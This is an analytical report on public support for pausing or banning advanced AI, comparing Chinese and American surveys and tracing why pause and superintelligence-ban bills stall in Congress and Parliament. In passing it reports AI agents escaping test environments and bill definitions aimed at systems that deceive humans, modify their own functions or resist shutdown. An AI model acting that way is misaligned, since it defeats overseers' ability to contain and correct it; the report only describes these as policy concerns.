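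- **Sample.** Nearly all the Chinese respondents already knew about large AI models, and many worked in research. YouGov surveyed American adults in general.
- **Recruitment.** YouGov selected people from its panel to resemble the population. The Center doesn't describe its recruitment and reports no weighting.
- **Framing.** YouGov's question gave only the case for a pause. Rethink Priorities also mentioned opponents and found 51% support.

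The effect of the answer options is large enough to calculate. Adding the supporters of the broader pause brings the Chinese figure to 33%. The 29.5% who doubted that a pause would be effective would have had to answer differently in the American poll, and the total depends on what they would have chosen:

All of them oppose a pause: 33%

They divide like the respondents who took a side (52% for, 48% against): 33 + 0.52 × 29.5 = 48%

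All of them support a pause: 33 + 29.5 = 62.5%

People who think a pause won't work have a reason to oppose it, so the middle figure is probably too high, and the last figure is very unlikely. A reasonable range is 33% to 48%. That leaves a gap of 10 to 28 points from YouGov's results and 3 to 18 points from Rethink Priorities' result. In the lower part of that range, most of the original gap comes from the answer options and the framing.

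The student survey allows a better comparison because its question was closer to the American ones.

| Survey | Respondents | For a pause | Against | Other answers | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Long-term AI, 2023 | 566 people in China | 33% | 31% | 36% | 52% |
| Corvino and Li, 2024 | 1,028 students in Beijing | 35% | 43% | 21% | 45% |
| YouGov, 2023 | US adults | 58–61% | 19–23% | 16–23% | 72–76% |
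| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | US adults | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |

Support was 16 points lower among the Chinese students than among Americans in the Rethink Priorities poll. Undecided respondents can't account for the gap, because similar shares of both groups took neither side. Age, education and sex might explain it, since the students were young, mostly male and among the most successful in the Chinese education system. Many could also expect careers that benefit from AI. A fair comparison would require asking students at leading American universities the same question.

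There is modest evidence that in 2023 and 2024, educated Chinese people with some experience of AI were less willing to pause it than Americans in general. Two groups of researchers found this with different methods, so it is less likely to be an accident of one questionnaire. But the samples leave out most of China's population, so they can't establish whether the two publics differed, or by how much.

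It is also hard to guess how the missing groups would have answered. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* estimates that 72% of China's workforce does jobs that require physical presence, compared with 47% in the United States. Factory workers and delivery riders have less immediate reason to fear today's AI, which might make them less interested in a pause. But they also have less to gain from chatbots at work, and many might have no opinion.

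### What surveys asked in 2025 and 2026

No survey published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked the Chinese public about a pause or ban on advanced AI, but researchers did ask about control and regulation. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) used a survey that Ipsos carried out in January 2026 with 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China. Chinese respondents agreed fairly strongly that machines must never make life-and-death decisions without human control, with an average rating of 5.49 on a seven-point scale whose midpoint is 4. In all nine countries, people supported fully autonomous lethal force less than any other military use of AI.

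That principle restricts what armies may do with AI but leaves companies free to develop more powerful systems. Worry about AI also doesn't necessarily mean support for a halt, since someone who believes AI is dangerous may instead want their own country to have it first. Across the study's nine countries, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military uses, perhaps because they thought their own country needed it for defence.

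*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of several countries, included questions on whether AI is an opportunity or a risk, how predictable its consequences are, and whether it requires regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation. This preference matters because a lasting halt would probably need an international agreement. However, the students surveyed in 2024 seem to see a need for international cooperation, since 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. The two findings are compatible if people want governments to cooperate while each makes its own rules.

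Surveys give very different impressions of how worried people in China are about AI's effect on work. ChinaTalk cites a 2025 report in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, in which 72% of young respondents were worried about good jobs and the impact of AI. It also cites a survey of more than 3,000 internet users by the Tencent Research Institute, part of the technology company Tencent, in which nearly 80% worried that AI would devalue their professional skills. In a 2026 University College London survey, by contrast, under 10% worried about AI destroying jobs.

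These results may conflict less than they seem to. A programmer can expect her skills to lose value without expecting AI to destroy jobs overall, and the *People's Daily* item combined AI with the general difficulty of finding good work. Answers also depend on whether the question is about jobs in general or the respondent's own. In a survey that Citigroup describes, most Chinese respondents expected AI to replace many jobs, but they were more divided on whether their own were secure, and a majority thought AI could improve their chances of earning more.

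Anxiety about AI can increase its use. Semafor's *View*, a commentary from July 2026, describes a fear of becoming obsolete and cites the rush to install OpenClaw, a program that handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst in Beijing, called the rush "closer to grassroots career panic", though many observers took it for enthusiasm. People who fear falling behind colleagues who use AI have a reason to learn it quickly, even if they would like its development to stop. Others have resisted, such as taxi drivers in Wuhan who protested against driverless taxis by repeatedly ordering and cancelling rides.

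Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* argues that reported optimism about AI can hide fear, given China's experience of mass layoffs in the 1990s. If so, a survey that asks only whether AI is more beneficial than harmful will miss that fear even when everyone answers honestly, because a person who expects AI to make the country richer may also expect to be worse off themselves.

### Preference falsification and list experiments

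Preference falsification, in which respondents deliberately conceal their views, is a different problem. In an authoritarian state, people may fear that officials will learn what they said, or may prefer to give the answer that seems proper. Either motive would lower measured support for a halt if people thought the government wanted AI to advance quickly.

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without revealing who they are. The researcher randomly splits respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of harmless statements, and the other sees the same list plus the sensitive statement. Respondents report how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. Because the groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their average counts estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement.

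Suppose that 500 people see three statements:

1. I shop online every week.
2. I follow a football team.
3. I prefer trains to planes.

They agree with 1.60 statements on average. Another 500 people see these three and also "The government should stop companies from building more powerful AI", and their average is 2.05. The estimated support for a halt is:

2.05 − 1.60 = 0.45, or 45%

If 35% of a third group say they support a halt when asked directly, the estimate suggests that 10% of people hide their support. All of these numbers are invented, but they illustrate a weakness of the method. The harmless statements make counts vary from person to person, which makes the estimate less precise. If counts typically differ from the average by about 0.9, the margin of error for the 45% is about 11 points, compared with about 4 points for a direct question to 500 people. An experiment of this size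 couldn't reliably detect that 10% were hiding their support.

The method also assumes that the extra statement doesn't change how people answer the others, and that people report their count honestly. Anyone who answers "four" reveals that they agree with the extra statement, so researchers use harmless statements for the other three and choose them so that few people would agree with all of them.

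List experiments in China have found that many people hide their political views. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, ran four of them in an online survey, using standard questions about support for the regime. Support was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher when people were asked directly. Self-censorship was most common among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that more than 90% supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments. They regard the lower figures as an upper limit on support, because some people may not trust the lists either.

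Concealment on this scale could explain the whole gap in support for a pause between the Chinese students and Americans. If 25% of the students had hidden their support, the true share would be 60%, about what YouGov found in the United States. Whether that is plausible depends on how sensitive the subject is.

### How sensitive AI is as a survey subject

People in China have often told pollsters that AI worries them, even when the pollster was state-owned. In a survey of 8,000 people by the state broadcaster CCTV and Tencent Research, 76% saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy (Soo, 2018, *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China*). The job worries in the *People's Daily* are a more recent example. If complaining about AI felt dangerous, these shares would probably be much lower.

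The students surveyed in 2024 were also willing to name a politically awkward risk. When they ranked the dangers of AI, surveillance or loss of privacy came first, with 27% making it their top choice, although the Chinese state uses AI for surveillance. They had already given a WeChat ID, which could in principle identify them. One of the two researchers later said that the students they spoke to seemed unworried about taking part and mostly amused, because personal surveys are so unusual in China. He called this only an impression, and students who were worried may never have started the questionnaire.

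Corvino and Li considered most of their questions apolitical, except those on government regulation and cooperation with the United States. On both topics, the majority answer matched the Chinese government's position. But Americans, who didn't have the same reason to hide their views, supported regulation almost as strongly, so the match doesn't prove that the Chinese students were hiding theirs.

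The question about a pause may be more political than the researchers assumed. People can worry about privacy or their jobs without contradicting government policy, but wanting to stop AI development does contradict it, because the party's leadership treats AI as essential to modernising the country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Semafor, describes the official message as "AI is great, let's go all in". State media also present optimism as the national view. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) cites a survey in which 69% of people in China said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and suggests that practical benefits and stronger legal safeguards explain this. People who have seen many such reports may repeat the optimistic view in surveys even if they aren't afraid to disagree.

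Some concealment is likely on a question about a halt, but probably much less than on questions about the party. More than a third of the students supported a pause despite providing an ID, which suggests that many didn't feel they had to hide that view. The amount of concealment is unknown because no published list experiment appears to have asked people in China about AI.

### Limits on foreign polling

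Rules issued by the National Bureau of Statistics in 2004 require foreign organisations to run surveys in mainland China through a licensed agency there. Their surveys on social questions also need official approval in advance, unlike ordinary market research. This gives pollsters an incentive to ask about products and shopping habits rather than policy, or to leave China out.

Many surveys leave China out, including the Pew Research Center's in 2025 and Public First's in 2026. Pew's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports that a median of 43% across 12 countries trust China to regulate AI, but China was not among them.

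These limits make a Chinese poll on a halt difficult but not impossible. Corvino, an American, and Li, who is Chinese, ran their survey without seeking official approval, and Corvino says nobody interfered. But they reached only students at two universities, and a national sample would attract more attention. The survey for Jungherr and colleagues is a more useful precedent, because Ipsos was able to ask 1,000 people in China in 2026 about machines using lethal force. A similar survey that asked about pausing AI development, with the same wording in China and the United States, would provide better evidence than any comparison based on the 27.4%.

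## When public support becomes law: the United States

In September 2026, 68% of likely voters in a Data for Progress poll supported a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Two months later the bill was still in committee, and the United States had no federal halt. Research on how American law follows opinion on other subjects helps show whether this gap between public support and law is unusual.

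### The public as a thermostat

Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, two political scientists, compare the public to a thermostat in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010). A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. In the same way, people ask for more of a policy when they have less than they want, and stop asking once the government has supplied it. The first equation defines that demand:

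R = P* − P

Here P* is the amount of policy people want, P is the amount they have, and R is how much more they want (or how much less, if R is negative). Many polls measure R by asking whether the government should do more or less. One example is Quinnipiac University's question on whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI.

The second equation describes how policy changes in response:

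ΔP = a + γR + βG

ΔP is the change in policy, R is what the public wanted the year before, and G is the party in power. γ measures how strongly policy follows opinion, β measures how much the governing party matters, and a is the change that would have happened regardless of opinion or party.

Suppose the strictness of AI regulation runs from 0 to 10, the public wants 6, current law is at 2, γ is 0.25, and nothing else affects policy. In the first year strictness rises by 1 (0.25 × 4), to 3. The public now wants only 3 more, so the second year adds 0.75. After four years strictness is at 4.7, and people still want 1.3 more. A government can respond every year and still take a long time to satisfy the public, so a gap between opinion and law at one moment doesn't prove that the government is ignoring the public.

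Soroka and Wlezien tested the model on several decades of public spending in the United States, Britain and Canada, including defence, health and education. In all three countries, spending tended to follow opinion and opinion tended to adjust to spending, especially in the areas people cared about most. The US government responded to opinion more than the other two did. They suggest this is because a parliamentary cabinet usually controls the legislature and is hard to correct between elections, while Congress and the president can correct each other. The British public reacted most clearly to changes in spending, probably because the United States and Canada are federations, where it is harder for people to tell which level of government did what.

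The United States may be a less promising place to turn support for a halt into law than this evidence suggests. Congress has to set spending every year and can raise it by a small amount, such as 2%, but it never has to vote on a halt. The separation of powers, which allows corrections to a budget, also gives several people the chance to block a new law.

### Average citizens, the affluent and interest groups

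In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied whose opinion the American government follows. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about specific changes in national policy, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They estimated support for each change among people with middle incomes and among the affluent (at the 90th percentile of income), and measured how far powerful interest groups favoured or opposed it.

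Considered alone, support from middle-income people predicted which policy changes the government made. It had almost no predictive power once Gilens and Page added support from affluent people and interest groups to the same model. In that model, going from the lowest to the highest support raised the predicted chance of a change by 76 percentage points for affluent people, 56 points for interest groups, and 3 points for middle-income people. The 3-point effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

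Critics reply that middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate in a model. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the same questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to show that the method can greatly underestimate the influence of average citizens. He also objected that the model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Gilens and Page argue that people who get what they want only because the affluent agree with them have no influence of their own.

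In the same data, policy changes that a narrow majority wanted happened about 30% of the time, and those that 80% wanted happened about 43% of the time. A typical proposal with 68% support would therefore be more likely to fail than to pass, even over four years. A bill that halts an industry's main line of research and creates a new government department is more ambitious than most of the proposals Gilens and Page studied.

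### How 68% support can cost a politician votes

Politicians also consider how many people would change their vote over an issue. Take 100 voters, of whom 68 support a bill and 25 oppose it, as in the Data for Progress poll. Suppose that 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents care enough to vote for or against a candidate because of it (these two percentages are invented):

Votes gained by backing the bill: 0.02 × 68 = 1.4

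Votes lost: 0.10 × 25 = 2.5

The candidate loses about 1% of the vote by siding with the majority. This can happen when a law would greatly harm a few people, who notice the harm, and benefit everyone else only slightly. A halt would harm the employees and investors of AI companies in this way, although people who expect AI to kill them also have a strong reason to base their vote on the issue.

Voters who care about a halt also need to know which party to reward. AP-NORC found that 23% of Americans trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither. A party could gain support by taking up the issue, but so far neither has much of a reputation on AI to defend, so neither obviously loses support by failing to act.

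### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Sanders' office called the bill "forthcoming" that day, though some reports treated it as already introduced. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

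The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities across most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the ban also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. The ban's scope would depend largely on how regulators interpreted these terms, since a broad reading of "deceive" could cover existing chatbots.

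The definition had changed by the time the bill was introduced. The definition in an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across "a broad range" of tasks. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that equals human reasoning. The earlier wording might therefore have banned a product already on the market.

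The pause applies to more systems. The Standard reports that the House bill covers AI trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that much computing, so the pause would affect all the leading companies. They could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or release any they had not already released. Apparently, models already in use could stay in use but could not be trained further.

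The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules, with no fixed end date. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, so even the bill's opponents would have a reason to fill them. After the pause, companies would need approval before releasing advanced systems to the public.

People who recklessly break certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others a 10-year ban from the industry. The sponsors also propose a "corporate death penalty" for companies. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, a company would lose its authorisation to operate and could forfeit assets and intellectual property. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reports that the bill would also commit the United States to seeking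 international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere. Casar told reporters that some people, including in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement.

Data for Progress published its poll two weeks before the bill was introduced, so respondents could judge only a description of it. At the time, Common Dreams described the ban as covering programs that surpass human cognition and resist being shut down. Under the bill as introduced, a program does not have to resist shutdown to be banned. The 68% also may not reflect what voters think of prison sentences or a new department, which opponents would probably emphasise in a campaign.

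Support for the bill was mixed. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice both medical progress and lower costs for families (ITIF (2026)). The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI's dangers, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Cautious legislators are less likely to back a bill that lacks the full support of safety campaigners.

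Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was among the original sponsors in the House. The Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both were still in committee in early November.

### Federal policy without a halt

President Trump opposes a halt and most mandatory rules for AI. The day before Sanders introduced the bill, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He seemed to mean AI in general, because he also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". He has issued an executive order that rules out mandatory licensing of new models. In June he set up a process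 for companies to voluntarily share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it doesn't require anyone to stop or slow development. It could still affect opinion, because under the thermostat model people who regard it as regulation would want fewer new laws.

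Congress has not passed the milder proposals either. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would fine companies at least $1 million for each day they violated it, according to *S. 2938* on the bill-tracking site Legisletter. By June 2026 the Senate had only referred it to the Commerce Committee, where one of the 28 members was a co-sponsor. Sanders's March 2026 bill to stop the construction of AI data centres went to the same committee and had no co-sponsors in April, according to Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026).

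Bills with support from both parties would require less. On the day that Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for the safe use of AI agents. Common Dreams notes that companies could ignore these guidelines. That month, ten House members from both parties also asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills because agents had escaped from test environments.

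States have been more active than Congress. A California law, for example, calls for independent oversight of AI companies, but no state has halted the development of advanced AI.

### AI in the November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate in the midterm elections of 3 November. Surveys differ widely on how much AI influenced voters. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, according to CBS News' exit polls (*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*).

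The results probably differ because Cygnal appears to have ranked issues by which one mattered most to voters, while CBS counted everyone who considered data centres a major factor, even if they also chose others. Nearly nine in ten voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. Someone who feared that a data centre would raise electricity bills could name the cost of living as the main reason for their vote and still call data centres a major factor.

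Those data centre figures don't measure support for halting AI. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributes much of the opposition to electricity prices, noise and other local effects. An Associated Press poll also found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Opposition to data centres is still somewhat related to views of AI itself. The CBS exit polls found that people who think AI does more harm than good oppose local data centres, while those who expect AI to help society are more open to them.

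The exit polls also show the limits of that opposition. Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, yet Republicans voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. For most of them, the issue didn't outweigh the other differences between the parties. Democratic candidates such as Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, made data centres central to their campaigns. But about three-quarters of voters that year were angry or dissatisfied with the direction of the country, so these candidates' victories can't show how many votes the issue won.

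The side that opposed data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Ballot measures let people vote against a data centre without abandoning their party, which avoids the usual problem of salience. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban on data centres, notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. Some banned construction, while others only required approval or changed zoning rules. Local residents also face the drawbacks of a data centre but may receive few of its benefits. A national halt on AI development would require people to give up possible benefits as well, so the local results are a poor guide to how a national vote would go.

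Industry money did not prevent these results. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that super PACs favouring AI development (political committees that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates) struggled to turn their spending into victories. This is a reason to doubt that AI companies can simply buy elections. But Gilens and Page measured interest groups' influence on policy rather than on elections, and the industry can still lobby legislators it failed to defeat.

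The 1% understates how widely voters wanted action. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, voters placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said the voters he encountered felt that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any one thing AI was doing. General anger like this can support many policies, including a halt, but it doesn't commit a new majority to any of them.

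### Where a halt can fail in Congress

A committee must first agree to consider a bill. Republicans controlled the committees that received the Sanders–Casar bill, and the three Senate bills described above all went to the same one. A majority of House members, normally 218, can bypass a committee by signing a petition to force a vote, but this requires as many supporters as passing the bill. Bills expire at the end of a Congress, so unless the Sanders–Casar bill passes by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then choose the committee chairs. The day after the election, Ansari called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda from its first day in power.

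In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Before the election, Democrats and the independents who sit with them had 47 seats. Unless they gained 13, they will need Republican votes for a halt. The Senate can pass some tax and spending measures with a simple majority, but not a ban on developing a technology. Even near-universal public support may not produce 60 votes. In April 2013, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a proposal to extend the checks failed in the Senate with 54 votes in favour.

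A bill to halt advanced AI that passed both chambers would need Trump's signature. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. His statements give little reason to expect him to sign, and his term lasts until January 2029.

Party division matters at each of these stages, although politicians are more divided than voters. In the Data for Progress poll, majorities of both Republicans and Democrats supported the bill. A Republican senator who voted for it would agree with most of the Republicans polled but oppose a Republican president, whose supporters may care more about loyalty to him than about AI. Some prominent conservatives, including Steve Bannon, want restrictions. Bannon and Sanders both attended a September conference on the subject. So far, no Republican bloc in Congress supports a halt.

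Democrats are divided too. The bill comes from the party's progressive wing, and other Democrats have proposed weaker measures. Representative Ro Khanna wants an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland has published a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California has sped up implementation of his state's oversight law. The Los Angeles Times links such proposals to the 2028 presidential election, because possible candidates want to show that they take AI seriously. Their choice of regulation suggests they don't think this requires supporting a halt.

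### Slow law or shallow opinion

One explanation for why there is no federal halt is that law changes more slowly than opinion. The bill was less than two months old in early November, and Gilens and Page allowed four years for a policy change. Pressure is also increasing, since a growing share of Americans think the government does too little to regulate AI. As the thermostat model would predict, politicians have begun to respond with plans and bills, though most of these propose regulation rather than a halt.

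Another explanation is that support for a halt is too shallow to move Congress. Some people may change their answer when they hear an alternative, and others may hold a firm view but not vote on it. There are signs of both. In the AIPI survey, support for a conditional ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was guardrails instead of no regulation, and Cygnal's 1% suggests that few people decide their vote on AI.

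Congress hasn't passed mandatory guardrails either, although large majorities in the same survey preferred them both to no regulation and to a ban. Low salience and the obstacles in Washington explain that failure better than preferences that change with the question, and they would block a halt even if support for it were equally firm. On present evidence, federal law lags behind opinion on regulating AI. It is much less clear that it lags behind opinion on a halt, because many supporters of a halt would apparently settle for less.

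The next Congress could test the thermostat model. If Congress passes strict guardrails and voters believe they work, support for a pause or a ban should fall, even if people are as afraid of superintelligence as before. If Congress passes nothing and incidents continue, support for a halt should grow, and more people may begin to base their votes on it. If Democrats move a pause bill through their committees to a vote and Republican senators or a veto stop it, the obstacle will be institutional. If Democrats control the agenda and still leave the bill in committee, they have probably concluded that few voters would punish them for it.

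## When public support becomes law: Britain and the European Union

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons faces few of the obstacles that a halt would meet in Congress. It needs no votes from other parties, and no president can veto its bills. In September 2026 about half of Britons preferred a pause in AI development, and a Labour MP introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but the Labour government refused to support it. In the European Union (EU), support for a pause was almost as high in the three member countries polled. But only the European Commission, which voters don't elect, can propose such a law.

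### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

The British bill grew out of a campaign by ControlAI, the group that commissioned YouGov's British poll of January 2025. The group began with no contacts in Parliament, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. By December 2025 more than 100 MPs and peers had joined its call for tighter rules, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Sobel, the Labour MP who later introduced the bill, said the number had passed 125 by the following summer.

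ControlAI's supporters in Parliament used procedures open to members outside the government. In January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked ministers in the House of Lords about their plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He thanked ControlAI for its help, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026). He chose to ask a question for short debate, which ends without a vote, so peers didn't have to take a position.

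In March, Alex Sobel and MPs from several parties proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres and AI models as a last resort. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggested that the amendment could provide the first legal definition of superintelligence. This emergency power would not have halted AI development, because companies could have kept developing more powerful systems until a minister used it, and perhaps afterwards.

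ControlAI lobbied MPs directly and may have persuaded many of them regardless of what their constituents thought, so this growth in parliamentary support doesn't show that MPs were following their voters.

### What the bill would prohibit

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which ControlAI had drafted, on 8 September 2026. Its text, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as any AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to overpower, get around or displace the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

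Under the American Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, a system can count because it exceeds human abilities in most fields. ControlAI's definition avoids arguments about how to measure intelligence, but it covers a different set of systems. A program that could only disable police and intelligence networks might be illegal, while a system that outperformed people at every mental task might be legal if it had no means of threatening the state. It is hard to see how anyone could be sure that such a system had no means of doing so.

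The obvious difficulty with a definition by effect is that nobody can observe the effect until the system exists, when it may be too late. The draft therefore also controls three kinds of "precursors":

- **Resources.** The government would have to list computing power as a precursor. Large suppliers would keep a register of their customers and report any suspected use for superintelligence.
- **Skills.** These are the abilities to hack into systems, manipulate people into seriously harmful acts, obtain large financial resources and develop dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human control. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them.
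- **Accelerants.** These are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft names one, the automation of AI research, and makes deliberate work on it a crime.

The rule on accelerants could stop some work that AI companies already do. It would apply when an AI system influences the aims or methods of AI research and no person has approved those aims or methods before each important stage. According to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the most capable models, Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development. Some of that work might be illegal under this rule if Anthropic did it in Britain.

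Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed superintelligence could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A court would also have to order the destruction of the models, data and hardware involved, except anything needed as evidence. Following an industry safety code would not be a defence. The ban would be permanent, with no end date or test for lifting it, which makes it stricter than the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement asked for.

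No published British poll asked about the bill's terms. The POLITICO poll didn't mention criminal penalties, automated research or a test based on national security, so the 51% who chose a pause can't be counted as supporters of the bill.

A British ban would also have limited reach. Most of the leading laboratories are American and could continue their work in the United States, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The draft would require the government to make progress towards an international agreement.

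### The letter and the government's answer

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and pursue an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service, and members of the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties.

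That breadth made the letter hard to dismiss as the project of one faction, but it had few signatories. Even if all 70 had been MPs, they would have made up only about 11% of the 650-member Commons. Signing a letter is also easier than voting against one's own government.

Before the letter, the government had replied that the bill was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day Sobel introduced the bill that ministers were still considering narrower measures against risks to national security. The government also rejected peers' proposal for emergency shutdown powers like those in Sobel's earlier amendment. According to Mondaq (2026), which publishes commentary by law firms, the Cabinet Office said that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not prevent development or misuse elsewhere.

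This is a reasonable argument against expecting much from a purely national measure. It is less persuasive against the bill as a whole, since its drafters also want an international ban and see a British law as a first step. It also doesn't explain why Britain lacks milder rules. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). More than a year after the election, no such bill had appeared. In July 2026 a minister answered a question in the Lords about AI legislation by pointing to a planned "regulation for growth" bill, according to Westminster Brief's transcript of 16 July.

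In mid-September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, also chaired by Sobel, asked for broader but less drastic legislation. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for a single AI regulator and stricter duties where the risk is higher. The committee found that British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block a release that would create unacceptable risks. Companies cooperate with the AI Security Institute voluntarily. Anthropic recently decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, according to Mondaq.

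Sobel was behind both proposals, so they are weaker evidence of separate demands than they appear. But the committee has members from both Houses and several parties, and it asked for regulation rather than a ban. As in the United States, regulation has wider political support than a halt, but the government has passed neither.

### Why the bill was unlikely to get a vote

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a ten-minute speech in favour of a new law. If the Commons then allows the MP to introduce the bill, the bill gets a first reading, a formality that doesn't commit anyone to its contents. MPs first debate the principle of a bill at second reading, and most bills of this kind never reach that stage.

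The main reason is time, since the government controls most of the Commons timetable and normally leaves 13 Fridays a session for other members' bills. MPs who win places in an annual ballot get first claim on those Fridays. According to Parallel Parliament's *Access to Finance for Women in Business* (2025), often only these MPs' bills have a chance to progress, and the rest depend on the government's support or on nobody objecting.

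The Commons was due to give Sobel's bill its second reading on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed it twelfth of 28 bills, and five of the 11 ahead of it came from one MP, the Conservative member for Christchurch. A Friday sitting normally lasts five hours, and a single contested bill can take up all of it. To reach Sobel's bill, MPs would have had to finish the 11 before it in an average of 27 minutes each.

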